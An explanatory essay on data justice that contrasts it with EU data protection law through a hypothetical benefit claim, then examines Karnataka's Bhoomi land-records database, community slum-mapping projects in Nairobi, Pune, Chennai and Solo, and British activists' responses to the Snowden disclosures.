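# Data Justice: Where the Idea Came From, What It Means, and How It Differs from Data Protection

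## Data protection, privacy and theories of justice

Data justice is an umbrella term for judging the collection and use of data by their fairness to people and groups. The phrase became established among academics between 2014 and 2017, and researchers, activists and policy bodies have since defined it in competing ways. Most of these definitions include the criticism that an organisation can comply fully with data protection law, which sets conditions for handling information about individuals, while some people benefit from the data and others are harmed. Whether this criticism is sound depends on what the law contains and what one means by justice.

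The argument arises from datafication, which means turning people's activities and circumstances into digital data that organisations can sort, analyse and act on. In *Data justice* (2022), the media scholar Lina Dencik and the computer scientist Javier Sanchez-Monedero use the word more loosely to mean the growing reliance on data-driven technology across social life.

Someone who used to mark their periods on a paper calendar may now enter the dates in an app. The company that runs it can search those dates, compare them with other users' records and predict the next cycle. The prediction is useful, but the dates can also show that a period is late. In *A Primer on Data and Social Justice*, Howson and Gillwald (2022) note the worry that such records could help to limit women's reproductive rights. They distinguish the risk to an individual user, whose record exposes her, from the risk to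 people who menstruate as a group. A rule or price based on the pooled data would also affect people who never installed the app.

### Privacy and data protection

Two rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights are relevant to that app. Article 7 protects private and family life, home and communications. Article 8, whose text is available in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 8*, covers personal data and reads more like a set of operating rules. Whoever handles the data must do so fairly, for specified purposes, and with the person's consent or another legitimate basis in law. People have the right to see the data about them and have errors corrected. An independent authority must supervise compliance with these rules.

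Privacy is a claim against unjustified intrusion, which can happen without a database, as when a neighbour opens someone's letters. Data protection applies when an organisation handles information about an identifiable person, however ordinary the information is. A city's list of library card holders barely intrudes on anyone, but the city still has to keep it accurate and secure and have a reason for keeping it.

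Lawyers disagree about whether privacy and data protection are two separate rights. González Fuster and Hijmans (2019), in *The EU rights to privacy and personal data protection*, present both sides and deliberately leave the question open. The case for two rights is that the Charter has an article for each, several countries passed their first data protection laws without privacy in mind, and EU data rules also exist to let data move freely between countries, which has nothing to do with privacy. The case for one is that the European Convention on Human Rights has no separate article on data, and its court treats data protection as part of private life.

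The EU's Court of Justice usually mentions the rights to privacy and data protection together, but it distinguished them slightly in its 2014 *Digital Rights* ruling, which struck down a law on the storage of communications records. The judges found that the law left the essence of privacy intact because it gave no access to the content of communications. For data protection, they considered whether the law upheld certain principles of data handling and security. The distinction matters here because an office that holds no intimate information about a person can still ruin her finances with an incorrect record.

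Data protection law began in 1970, when the German state of Hesse passed the first act. Sweden passed a national one in 1973, and France followed in 1978. In 1981 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted Convention 108, a treaty on the automatic processing of personal data, because existing privacy rules seemed too weak for the new technology. In 1983 Germany's constitutional court developed the idea of "informational self-determination", a person's authority over the use of her own data. The EU passed a directive in 1995 and proclaimed its Charter of Fundamental Rights in 2000, which became binding in 2009. In April 2016 it replaced the directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Amendments to the GDPR are under negotiation, though White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating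 stance* that the member states want to keep its definition of personal data.

### One benefit claim under the GDPR

Suppose a woman loses her job and asks her city for help with the rent. She fills in a form and uploads her bank statements. The city's software compares the statements with tax and housing records and scores her claim for fraud risk.

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. This includes her name, rent and bank statements, as well as the fraud score, which relates to her even though she never supplied it. The definition excludes a table showing that claims from her district take nine days longer than average, as long as nobody can identify individuals from it. The city is the controller, the party with the main legal duties, because it decides why and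 how to process the data. The company that runs the software on the city's instructions is a processor, with lighter duties.

The city needs a lawful basis, and Article 6 has six:

- consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- someone's vital interests
- a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority
- the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the person's own interests outweigh them

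When a city handles a benefit claim, it will rely on a legal obligation or a public task as its legal basis under the GDPR. Both must be grounded in EU or national law that serves a public interest and is proportionate to it. Many people think of the GDPR as a law about consent, and Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero describe it that way too, but this is wrong for a benefit claim. Consent counts only if the person gives it freely and can withdraw it, and someone who needs rent money is in no position to refuse. The city can't rely on legitimate interests either, because public authorities may not use that basis for their official tasks. If the claimant also claims for a disability, her health data fall under Article 9, which forbids their use unless an exception applies, such as the one for social security law with proper safeguards.

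Whether the city may hold her data therefore doesn't depend on her agreement. The rest of the regulation protects her, starting with the principles in Article 5. Under purpose limitation, the city may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. If the parking department wanted her bank statements to chase unpaid fines, the city would have to weigh the link between the two purposes, the context in which she provided the statements and the consequences for her. A legislature can override that test with a law that is necessary and proportionate, for aims that include taxation and social security. Under minimisation, the city may collect only the data it needs for the decision. That certainly includes her income, but a list of every shop she visited would be hard to justify.

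Article 5 also requires fairness, which the GDPR never defines, although Article 4 defines twenty-six other terms. Processing must be fair "in relation to the data subject", meaning the person whom the data describe. A court could interpret that phrase broadly, but the natural starting point is what the city did to this claimant, and a comparison between her district and a richer one doesn't easily fit the wording.

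She can ask for a free copy of her data, and the city has a month to answer, or three if the request is complex. If the records still show her old job, the city must correct them without undue delay. She can also object to the processing on grounds particular to her situation, and the city must then stop unless it shows compelling reasons to continue. National law may restrict all of these rights, again for social security among other aims, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate.

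Article 22 gives her a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. If an official really reviews the score before refusing the claim, the article probably doesn't apply. Even if no official is involved, national law may authorise the automated decision, provided it lays down suitable safeguards. For a public benefit, the legislature chooses those safeguards, because the GDPR sets specific minimums, such as human review and a chance to contest the result, only for automated decisions that rest on a contract or explicit consent.

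Before switching on the scoring system, the city would almost certainly have to carry out an impact assessment under Article 35, describing the system, judging whether it is necessary and proportionate, and setting out the risks to people and the measures to address them. The process need not be fully automated, because the duty covers any systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that feeds into decisions this serious. If a high risk would remain, the city must consult the regulator before going ahead. This is the part of the GDPR that comes closest to judging a whole system, but its weakness is that the city assesses its own system. The city has to seek claimants' views only "where appropriate", and Article 35 does not require it to publish the result.

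If the city breaks these rules, the regulator can order it to limit or stop the processing. Fines for breaching the principles or people's rights run up to €20 million or, for a business, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The ceilings for skipping an impact assessment are half those amounts. But each member state decides whether regulators may fine public authorities at all, so the maker of a period-tracking app can be fined in a city where the benefits office is exempt. The claimant may also sue for compensation, for distress as well as lost money.

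Few people who are behind on the rent will take their city to court, but Article 80 of the GDPR lets them mandate a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them. Member states may also let organisations act without a mandate, though not to claim compensation. A German consumer federation sued without a mandate and without relying on a breach of any particular person's rights. In *Case C-319/20* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed that associations may do this where national law gives them standing, as the National Law Review explains.

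Article 80 partly answers Howson and Gillwald's criticism that data protection deals only with individuals. They also say that current frameworks treat data as personal property, which misreads the GDPR. The claimant doesn't own her file, but she has rights against the city, which may process it without her consent. Their stronger point is that much of the value and harm of data comes from pooling them, while the rights belong to individuals. An association that sues under Article 80 is still enforcing those individual rights.

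### Four ideas of justice

Now suppose the city does everything properly. Has it treated its claimants justly? Philosophers have at least four ways of going at this.

One is distribution, meaning who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. Suppose the city has 10,000 claimants, half of them in its poorer districts, and the software flags 500 people in the poorer half for investigation and 100 in the rest. If nine in ten of those flagged in each half turn out to be honest, 450 honest people in the poorer districts wait weeks for their rent money, against 90 elsewhere. Every file may be accurate and every use of it lawful. A defender of the software can point out that its flags are equally accurate in both halves of the city, with one in ten correct. A critic will answer that an honest person in the poorer half is about five times as likely to have her money held up. They agree on the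 figures but disagree about which kind of equality matters more, and an audit of the data can't settle that.

Fair procedure is about how officials reach a decision, whatever the outcome. The philosopher John Rawls used the criminal trial as an example of imperfect procedural justice, where there is a right answer but no method is sure to find it. Benefit claims are like that. Since mistakes are certain, claimants are owed notice, reasons, a chance to reply and someone to appeal to. If the city rightly refuses a claim but never explains why, it has still wronged the claimant. The GDPR is strongest here, because access, correction and the right to contest are all procedural. These rights give a claimant a hearing about her own file, but no say over the rules that the software applies to everyone.

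Recognition concerns whether institutions treat people as full members of society or as lesser ones, including through the categories they use. Suppose the claimant lives with her sister and her sister's children, and the form offers only "single" or "couple". She ticks "single", which is true, but the software treats her sister as a partner she has failed to declare. Howson and Gillwald describe this sort of harm, in which a dataset's designers impose labels that don't fit or erase distinctions people value. The right to correction helps only a little. She may add a statement to complete her record, but her entry is already accurate. The fault lies in the form, and paying her in full wouldn't fix that either.

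The idea of capabilities comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who has argued since 1979 that equality should be measured by what people are able to do and be. He rejected measuring it by resources alone because people differ in what they can do with the same resources. Two claimants may have the same right to see their files, but one has a laptop and a cousin who is a lawyer, while the other cannot read the language of the reply. Sen also distinguished what a person does from what she could have done. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the first has a choice. Similarly, a resident who decides not to claim and one who gives up on the website look identical in the city's records. The approach is hard to turn into rules, because Sen deliberately declined to fix a list of the capabilities that count, and a regulator cannot easily fine a city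 for leaving people with fewer capabilities than they could have.

These ideas can conflict with each other and with data protection. The city needs to know who belongs to an ethnic minority to find out whether its checks affect that minority more harshly than others, but Article 9 restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. Some members of the minority may also prefer, with good reason, that the city not keep a list of them.

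### Fraser's three questions

Nancy Fraser, an American political philosopher, offers a way to sort out such disputes. Ferrarese (2015), in *Nancy Fraser and the Theory of Participatory Parity*, presents her standard of justice as equal participation in all spheres of life. Poverty and contempt can both keep people from taking part as equals. Fraser (2004), in *Re-Framing Justice for a Globalizing World*, added a political dimension, representation, to distribution and recognition in response to questions about borders. Fraser (2005), in *Re-Framing Justice in a Globalizing World*, observed that people arguing about justice used to assume that they were citizens of one state and that this state would supply the remedy. Without that assumption, people disagree about more than who should get what. Fraser (2008), in "Abnormal Justice", reduced the disagreement to three questions: what is owed,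 to whom, and how it is decided.

Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero apply three questions to data: what justice concerns, who it covers, and how disputes about it should be settled. None has an easy answer. A claim about data might concern how they are distributed as a resource, what organisations infer from them, or how people produce them and give them meaning. It is hard to settle who is covered because data travel so far that the people who make a decision and the people who live with it may not belong to the same political community. It is also unclear whether courts and governments are still the right arbiters when technology companies have taken over some of the work of governing.

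The GDPR gives fairly narrow answers to Fraser's questions. It entitles individuals to lawful, fair and transparent handling of the personal data that describe them. The controller decides first, and a regulator or a court may correct the decision afterwards. In the benefit case, those answers leave out the neighbours whose old claims were used to build the fraud score, unless they can show that the city misused their own data. They also leave out any vote on whether to score claimants at all, which would have to come from the city council.

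The law's narrowness also makes it usable. If the city has the claimant's job wrong, she can use Article 16 to have it corrected, on her own and with a letter. The 450 honest people under investigation are harder to help. The fairness principle, the impact assessment or discrimination law might help them, but the right of access shows each of them only her own file, so none of them can see the pattern. Fixing the missing box for sisters takes a better form and somebody with the standing to demand one. If the benefit is too small to pay the rent, no rule about data will help, and the remedy is up to whoever sets the rate. So for any data practice that people call unjust, the questions are whether the law already covers the harm and, if not, what would.

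## Land records and slum maps: when more open data widens inequality

Campaigners for open government data want states to publish their records for anyone to use. An official who controls a file can charge people to see it or alter it without their knowledge, so publishing it should help those with the least influence. The southern Indian state of Karnataka tried this with land records.

Until 2002, about 9,000 village accountants kept Karnataka's land records by hand. A farmer who wanted a bank loan needed a copy of the Record of Rights, Tenancy and Crops (RTC), which shows who holds a plot and what grows on it. Rajeev Chawla, the official who ran the reform, writes in *Bhoomi* that accountants took three days to a month to provide a copy and that a typical bribe was 100 to 2,000 rupees. Someone who wanted an entry worded ambiguously might pay 10,000.

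The state put 20 million of these records into a database and named it Bhoomi, the local word for land. Village accountants could no longer issue handwritten copies. Anyone, not just the owner, could go to one of 177 sub-district offices, give an owner's name or a plot number, and buy a printout for 15 rupees, then about a third of a dollar.

### Who gained from Bhoomi

Chawla's best evidence is a July 2002 survey by the Public Affairs Council, an independent group in Bangalore. About two-thirds of people who had used the old system said they had paid bribes, compared with 3% of those who used the new kiosks. About 72% of kiosk users got their record in a single visit, compared with only 5% before.

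But a survey of kiosk users misses anyone who never reached a kiosk. LBSNAA, the academy that trains India's senior civil servants, studied Gulbarga district for the national government. It reported in April 2003 that accountants had much less scope to tamper with records or harass people, but that farmers did not find copies significantly easier to get, because the office was far from the village. One farmer in the Bijapur region, whose complaint Chawla reprints, paid 10 rupees for the bus on top of the fee and sometimes queued for two days. Officials had also hoped better records would help land reform by exposing unrecorded tenants and holdings above the legal limit. The evaluators' survey found no such case, according to a summary by The Communication Initiative.

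Benjamin, Bhuvaneswari and colleagues (2007), in *Bhoomi*, reached a much harsher verdict from detailed fieldwork around Bangalore, where the land market was booming. They found more corruption, many more bribes and slower land deals. The 2002 survey, which seems to contradict this, asked mainly about getting a copy of a record, while Benjamin and colleagues looked at land changing hands. Updating a record after a sale or an inheritance still took an official's approval, and Chawla concedes that officers kept a good deal of discretion there. So bribery could well have fallen for copies and risen for updates.

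Benjamin and colleagues blame moving the records and their management from the village council to the district. *Control, de-politicization and the eState*, another long case study of Bhoomi, also concludes that the system mainly centralised control in the upper ranks of the bureaucracy. Poor households had often known somebody at village level who could help them, but few knew anybody higher up.

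Karnataka has since automated much of this work. Sukumaran (2025) reports that 67% of a year's updates now go through without any manual step. That leaves fewer opportunities for bribery, but the software still starts from the owner already listed in the database.

Many of those names came from disputed paper records. In a December 2012 Associated Press report carried by Dawn, the land rights activist Yashoda Puttappa said her family had a claim to 1.6 hectares that a wealthy upper-caste neighbour had illegally taken from her grandfather in the 1940s, as supposed repayment of a loan. The database shows the neighbour's claim. Puttappa thought Bhoomi prevented new forgeries well but made old land grabs look legitimate. Chawla said of the data, "We all knew it was garbage," but by the time he had cleaned it, more garbage would have come in. He expected the errors to work their way out as people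 sold land, which could take decades.

According to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Computerisation of Land Records in Karnataka*, which covers the period to March 2007, people in seven districts filed 289,489 requests for corrections in the year after the database went live. In three sub-districts, 53,069 entries gave a plot's area as zero. The data entry form recorded owners as male by default, and the auditor found 1,041 women listed as men. The state government replied that the default affected only its management reports, not anyone's title. But Chawla had hoped those reports would reveal how little land women own and lead to reform. Because of the default, they would have exaggerated the gap.

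Opening the records also changed who could use them. Raman reports in *The Rhetoric and Reality of Transparency* that courts now accepted only the digital RTC as proof of a claim. Many poor people relied on other papers, such as agreements on stamped paper made in front of village elders, and the database had fewer categories of tenure than the paper records. Property developers became the main customers for RTC searches in Bangalore. Small developers had put sites together through local knowledge and contacts, but with open records, a large firm that knew the survey numbers could look up each plot's status and see which ones were in dispute. Raman reports that developers used this information, along with money, physical force and news of family crises, to make owners sell. Some landholders said open records weakened their position against estate agents.

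### What one land dispute can prove

Raman is more cautious than some people who have retold her work. Her most detailed case comes from the neighbouring state of Tamil Nadu, not from Bhoomi. Dalits, whom the caste system puts at the bottom, were contesting three acres beside a forest near the town of Marakkanam. A man from a higher caste held a title that the village council had issued in the 1970s, when his caste dominated the council. The Dalit group said the land had been forest commons.

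To prove it, they asked the Forest Department for its old survey maps under India's Right to Information Act, which lets citizens demand government files, but they got evasive answers. In 2006 somebody attacked their leader, and the dispute was still going on when Raman wrote. They did have the old village accountant's records, which they had obtained through family ties and contacts in the village council.

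So the Dalit group wanted more disclosure, and the department's secrecy helped the man with the title. Raman doubts that releasing every record would settle such a case, because the departments' files conflict and someone still has to decide which ones count. She says she isn't arguing for secrecy. She worries about what happens when the state publishes one kind of record, treats it as the only valid kind, and leaves the poor to compete with developers over its contents.

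Tom Slee's 2012 essay *Seeing Like a Geek*, on the blog Crooked Timber, retold the story as a pro-poor project that harmed the poor, and moved quickly from the three acres to evictions across whole cities. Jeffrey Alan Johnson, an American scholar who drew on Raman's paper, went further, saying that digitisation completely excluded the claims of India's lowest classes and that they lost land they had long occupied. Raman found a risk of this, and some evidence of developers putting pressure on owners, but she didn't find that it had happened to a whole class.

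### Johnson's case for information justice

Johnson's 2014 argument for a theory of "information justice" doesn't depend on the land example. He described three problems of justice that, he argued, open data raises and its advocates had overlooked. He left the principles of a theory for later.

Open data can widen inequality partly because social privilege gets into a dataset while people are compiling it. The US census misses minority households more often than others, partly because people with two jobs are rarely at home. If a city counts building violations by adding up residents' complaints, it may find as many in rich districts as in poor ones, because wealthy people complain about smaller things. Publishing either dataset spreads the distortion. Bhoomi's designers assumed that each plot had an individual owner, so the database had no good way to record land that a community held in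 common.

Users also differ in what they can do with the same data. A farmer can look up her own plot, while a developer can look up every plot along a planned road, find the owners in difficulty and pay lawyers to act on that information. The developer gains far more from the records, even though they are equally open to both. The Bangalore evidence supports this part of Johnson's argument best.

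Johnson's third problem is that data systems discipline people. He takes the idea from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who described how institutions observe and measure people to make them conform to a norm. Some universities use software that recommends courses by predicting a student's grades. It doesn't measure how much a course would challenge the student, so its advice steers her towards the university's goal of on-time graduation. In Karnataka, people with a shared or informal claim to land had to turn it into something the RTC could record, or go without proof.

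An advocate of open data could still propose better data and help for people who struggle to use it. Those remedies would have done something for the women whom the database listed as men, but much less about the developers, who benefited more when the data were accurate. Johnson wanted to add moral questions for judging data practices, and to explore what a social movement for information justice might do. The technologist Eleanor Saitta had already called on Twitter in 2012 for a data justice movement as a counterweight to open data. Indigenous peoples also object that open data can put information about them beyond their control.

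### Data justice for development

Richard Heeks, who studies digital technology and development at the University of Manchester, and Renken took up the term "data justice" for international development. *Data Justice For Development* distinguishes three mainstream readings of the term. On the instrumental reading, which Heeks sums up in a blog post, holding or handling data is neither just nor unjust in itself, and only the purpose matters. On this reading, it is fine for a farmer to search land records to get a loan, but not for someone planning to force her out to make the same search.

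The procedural reading concerns whether people consented to how others process data about them. It doesn't suit a land register, which would be useless if people could opt out. The distributive reading concerns who has which data, and it becomes a rights-based reading if the focus shifts to rights to privacy, access, control and representation. By the rights-based standard, Bhoomi had mixed results, because farmers gained access to their records but lost some of the privacy that had protected them from buyers.

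Heeks and Renken raise four critiques of these readings:

- The small data critique concerns people as users of data. A village that keeps its own list of broken water pumps is using data, and mainstream accounts tend to see its residents only as a source of data for others.
- The sustainability critique asks whether a data practice can last. A map that nobody can afford to update soon misleads the people who rely on it.
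- The Senian critique applies Sen's idea of capabilities to data, so that equal access doesn't count as equality if some people can do little with it.
- The structural critique is that social arrangements largely determine who has data and who benefits. A fair rule for handling records won't change who owns the land or who can afford a lawyer.

Heeks and Renken think the structural critique should be the foundation. In *A Structural Model and Manifesto for Data Justice for International Development*, Heeks later defined structural data justice as the degree to which a society has the data-related institutions, relations and knowledge that people need for a good life. This definition is so broad that it is hard to say what it excludes. Heeks revised the model using fieldwork in India and Kenya, and required it to explain both how society shapes data systems and how data systems change society.

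### Four maps of poor neighbourhoods

The fullest test of these ideas is *An Applied Data Justice Framework* (Heeks and Shekhar, 2019), which examined four community mapping projects meant to help the poor in Nairobi, Pune, Chennai and the Indonesian city of Solo. All four began between 2006 and 2010. City officials planned badly for slums because they knew little about them. In Chennai, for example, the city put new public toilets where it had spare land because it had no data on where people were concentrated.

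The evidence comes from nine interviews with senior people in the organisations that ran the projects, and from project evaluations and other researchers' work. Residents' views are reported only second-hand. Satyarupa Shekhar worked for a group involved in the Chennai project, though that doesn't seem to have made the findings more favourable.

The framework has five dimensions. Procedural justice is fairness in handling the data, instrumental justice is fairness in the results, and rights-based justice concerns representation, privacy, access and ownership. Structural justice concerns whether power and interests in the wider society support fair outcomes. Distributive justice applies to the other four and concerns who gets how much of each. Map Kibera, which two American development activists started in 2009, illustrates these dimensions. Kibera is a slum in Nairobi with very roughly 250,000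 people.

**Procedural.** Map Kibera was the only one of the four in which local people gathered the data. It paid young residents to record clinics, schools and water points, and they gained skills and contacts. Outsiders generally processed the data and drew the maps, and most residents had no part in any stage.

**Rights-based.** The map added Kibera to the city's data. A district education officer had expected about 100 schools there, and the mappers found more than 330. But some schools and pharmacies did not want to be mapped because they feared the authorities would close them. Some pharmacies were selling stolen drugs, while a school might only lack a licence. Once the data were online, residents also lost control over who used them. The political scientist James Scott uses "legibility" to describe how a state simplifies and standardises what it knows about people so that it can govern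 them. A map that helps one agency place a water point can help another plan a demolition. Linnet Taylor's three-pillar account of data justice also centres on this tension between being seen and being left alone.

**Instrumental.** The government used the data to direct more resources to Kibera's schools, and included some teachers from informal schools in its activities. Most of the money went to the quarter of schools that the government ran. The other 250 or so schools were newly on the map but mostly not much better off. Charities and development agencies also used the data to plan education funding and to place water and toilet facilities. Hardly anyone tracked the results, so the evidence for them is mostly anecdotal.

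**Structural.** International donors, who funded much of the work, would pay for a map, which is visible and quick to make, but were much less interested in the slow work of getting officials to act on it. The project also avoided data on evictions and demolitions, which could have done most to hold the government to account. Its leaders thought that publishing these data could lead to protests, which the police would put down violently, and that the state might shut the organisation down.

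The benefits were distributed unequally. Residents gained some knowledge of local services and some pride in seeing their neighbourhood recorded. The young mappers gained more, the professionals who processed the data more still, and the organisation most of all. Its founders' social enterprise later applied the expertise in other slums in Africa and the Middle East.

The other three projects ran into similar limits. In Pune, a local charity used its maps to draw up a city budget according to need, but local politicians undid it. About 40% of the city's people lived in slums, which received 10% of the budget for improvements. In Solo, the mayor, Joko Widodo, who later became Indonesia's president, made the maps an official part of neighbourhood budget meetings. But richer residents dominated the meetings, and the spending went disproportionately to the least poor areas. Chennai built 15 homeless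 shelters, although the data showed a need for 75. Some settlements there refused to take part because they thought attracting attention would get them evicted.

Heeks and Shekhar conclude that the projects brought modest gains to poor communities but larger ones to outside organisations and wealthier residents, so relative inequality probably increased. Heeks adds that qualitative research can't measure this exactly, and that the gains still justify the projects.

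The evidence that inequality increased is weaker than the evidence for the gains. Pune's budget already favoured powerful councillors' wards before the mapping, and Solo's spending might have been just as skewed without maps. The study has no comparison that would isolate the maps' effect. It is also hard to say whether a professional's new software skills outweigh a new water point for a few hundred families. The cases do show that better data about the poor did little to reduce inequality, even when the people collecting the data wanted to reduce it. The framework doesn't settle the old dispute over whether a wider gap matters if the poorest are also better off.

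### Who has to put it right

India, Kenya and Indonesia had no general data protection statute when these projects began, but even the GDPR would not have changed much. An RTC is personal data because it names the landholder, but a state can run a land register as a public task. A woman listed as a man could have the entry corrected. Puttappa would have more trouble, because a data protection regulator won't decide who owned a field in the 1940s. Most of the Kibera map isn't personal data. A developer who kept files on landowners' family troubles would be the most likely to break the law, since the developer would normally have to tell the landowners and show a lawful basis for keeping the files.

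The justice framing identifies harms that the law misses here, such as the developer's advantage over the farmer and the shelters that Chennai didn't build. But it is vague about who must address them. When the auditor found mistakes in Bhoomi, it could name the department responsible, and the state government had to reply. Heeks's manifesto for data justice has twelve points, including promoting data rights, supporting small data and lobbying for new laws, but most of them don't specify who owes what to whom.

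Iris Marion Young, an American political philosopher whose work Heeks and Renken propose to build on, argued that everyone whose ordinary actions help sustain an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it, even if none of them has done anything wrong. That would include the donor who paid only for the map, the official who ignored it and perhaps the developer who looked up the plot. This is a plausible account of moral responsibility, but Puttappa could not use it to take anyone to court.

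Many writers on data justice would instead give the people concerned a say in the design. Solo did something like this, but its richer residents did most of the talking. *The politics of data justice* (2025) criticises the field for relying on participation without discussing what it can mean under authoritarian rule. Map Kibera's silence about evictions suggests that the problem also exists outside dictatorships.

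More specific duties are possible. Karnataka's legislature could require courts to consider older papers alongside the RTC, which would help people whose claims never reached the database. Donors could fund a map only if the city commits in writing to act on it, and pay someone to check that it does. The first would change the law of evidence and the second would be a term in a funding agreement, so neither would depend on data protection law.

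## The Snowden disclosures and the activists who left surveillance to specialists

In June 2013 newspapers started publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had copied. People in richer countries began to learn how much their own governments could see. Through a programme called Prism, the NSA obtained people's communications from companies including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. Through another, Upstream, it took data from the cables that carry internet traffic. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had run similar programmes since 2010, according to Liberties' *Landmark Mass Surveillance Ruling Affects Europeans Far Beyond UK Borders*, and it could also draw on American material.

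The agencies' targets included people few would call dangerous. *Towards data justice* (Dencik, Hintz and Cable, 2016) lists UNICEF, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the medical charity Médecins du Monde among the organisations on a watchlist. GCHQ had also tapped fibre-optic cables to log visitors to the WikiLeaks site and the search terms that led them there.

Snowden and others worried that people who think the state is watching will stop saying and reading things that are legal. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. After the leaks, American writers said in a survey that they were censoring themselves, and researchers counted fewer views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism. Dencik and colleagues cite this evidence but concede that the effect is hard to prove and still controversial.

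### Encryption and lobbying

Opponents of surveillance mostly tried to make it technically harder or to change the law. The technical work centred on encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can read it. Volunteers ran "crypto-parties" to teach people to use the Tor browser, which hides where a user is connecting from, and Signal, an app for encrypted calls and texts. Groups such as Riseup offered email lists and blogs on their own servers, though far more activists stayed with Gmail and Facebook. Large companies also joined in. WhatsApp encrypted its users' messages, and Apple's public fight with the FBI in early 2016 made it look like its customers' protector.

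On the legal side, Privacy International, the Open Rights Group, Big Brother Watch, Liberty and others formed a coalition called Don't Spy On Us. They lobbied over the bill that became Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 and took GCHQ to court. One campaigner said that organisations like theirs would once have just tried to block such a law, probably without success, but could now tell the Home Office how to improve it.

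Both kinds of work need expertise, since few people can read a surveillance bill closely and most encryption tools at the time took some effort to learn. Dencik and her colleagues, then at Cardiff University, wanted to know whether people who campaigned about wages, war or housing had also taken up surveillance.

### Eleven campaigners in 2015

Between March and June 2015 they interviewed 11 British campaigners, eight in person and three over Skype, for about an hour each. They asked the campaigners about their experience of surveillance, their views of the leaks and of state surveillance in general, their online habits, and anything they had changed since 2013.

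The researchers chose groups that covered a range of causes and had a more or less adversarial relationship with the state, and they found most of them through existing contacts. They left out groups that specialised in digital rights or technology. Within each group, they avoided whoever was responsible for its communication systems. The final list had:

- Greenpeace and an anti-fracking activist
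- the Stop the War Coalition and the Campaign Against Arms Trade
- the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Global Justice Now, the People's Assembly Against Austerity, and ACORN, which organises around housing
- the Muslim Association of Britain, the Muslim Council of Wales, and CAGE, which defends people affected by the "war on terror"

Most interviewees were not surprised by Snowden's disclosures, although the scale exceeded what many had expected. Undercover police had infiltrated British protest groups for years, and many interviewees had experienced this or knew someone who had. When they talked about surveillance, they tended to think of infiltrators before databases. The anti-fracking activist described police ringing venues before meetings to warn them off. For the Campaign Against Arms Trade, the leaks had confirmed what people suspected without changing "a single aspect of how we work".

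Greenpeace was the exception. It reviewed and changed its communication systems as a direct result of the leaks and had the most thorough protection of any group in the study. CAGE also made significant changes, but only after the interviews.

Several others took precautions for particular tasks, hiding their identity when researching a target, encrypting emails that contained personal data, or meeting face to face to plan an action. For everything else they depended on the big platforms. The People's Assembly used an app that invited Facebook contacts to events 500 at a time, and ACORN used NationBuilder, campaign software that pulls in supporters' social media profiles. So the campaigners were also collecting data about people. Knowing that the authorities might be reading, they chose their words carefully, and the interviewee from the Muslim Council of Wales advised members to think about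 how a statement "could be misconstrued".

Some activists avoided encryption for practical reasons. The ACORN activist wanted to email a few thousand people without spending days or weeks learning how. Others thought using it would send the wrong signal. The TUC interviewee said that unions were mass movements, not secret organisations, and that their messages were easy to find anyway. The Stop the War activist said "We've got nothing to hide", was ready to argue with the security services in public, and guessed that encryption probably wouldn't work. Several interviewees felt that surveillance was a worry for radicals and that the state had little interest in mainstream groups like theirs.

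"Nothing to hide" doesn't help the Muslim Council's members, who had done nothing illegal either but worried about being misread. The argument is reasonable if the only danger is that the police will uncover a crime. How safe people feel being open depends partly on who they are, and the researchers could have said more about this difference within their sample.

The interviewees sympathised with privacy campaigners but saw surveillance as an issue for other groups. The anti-fracking activist said, "I don't think it's for us to campaign on surveillance," since other organisations were already doing that work. The People's Assembly interviewee said it was an issue you need to "specialise" in.

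The 11 interviews can show that these reasons exist and how people put them together, but not how common they are among British activists, or even within the TUC, which had millions of members but only one interviewee. The researchers also deliberately left out people who worked on digital rights, so it isn't very surprising that those who remained saw digital rights as other people's work. The reasons they gave are better evidence, as is the fact that even people with first-hand experience of police spies had mostly not changed how they communicated.

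The results also soon became outdated. CAGE changed its systems shortly after its interview, and that December it took part in a large hackers' convention for the first time. In April 2016 WhatsApp turned on encryption for all its users, so a campaigner who found encryption too much trouble in 2015 could have been using it a year later without noticing.

Dencik and her colleagues accept that activists have limited time and must choose what to work on. A housing group that leaves surveillance to Privacy International may be dividing the labour sensibly. This is a mistake only if data systems affect housing itself, and the interviews weren't designed to find that out.

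### Data as part of every cause

The authors argue separately for that link, which they call "data justice". They define it as the implications of data-driven processes for the pursuit of "substantive social and economic justice claims". Substantive claims concern what people end up with, such as a home or a fair wage, and not only whether someone followed the right procedure. The authors place these processes at the core of what the scholar Shoshana Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism, in which companies make money by predicting and changing people's behaviour.

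Their definition covers both the surveillance of activists, which can frighten them into silence, and the use of data to govern everyone else. If the police read a tenants' group's Facebook page, a privacy campaigner would see the problem at once. But suppose landlords in the same city start buying scores that predict which applicants will pay late, and the group's members can no longer find anywhere to rent. Data has then become a housing issue even though nobody has spied on the group, and the group will miss it if it leaves data to specialists.

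Dencik and her colleagues also think the specialists overlook some problems. Digital rights groups often present targeted surveillance as the harmless alternative to mass surveillance. But minorities and political activists are the usual targets, so banning only bulk collection might do little for CAGE. Campaigners who rely on encryption from Silicon Valley companies also risk seeing them as protectors, even though the companies collect much of the data.

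The definition doesn't say how to tell a just use of data from an unjust one. The article is presented as an introduction to the idea and mostly offers questions to pursue about workers' rights, welfare, the environment, poverty and conflict. The definition works better as a reason for a union or a tenants' group to take an interest in data than as a standard for judging a particular database.

The Cardiff researchers weren't the first to use the name. In March 2015, the month their interviews began, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil announced a US organisation called Data Justice in a post on her blog, mathbabe, titled *Data Justice Launches!* (2015). The lawyer Nathan Newman directed it, and the law professor Frank Pasquale was also involved. Its aim, according to its subtitle, was to challenge "Rising Exploitation and Economic Inequality from Big Data". The Cardiff researchers describe it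 as a consumer group.

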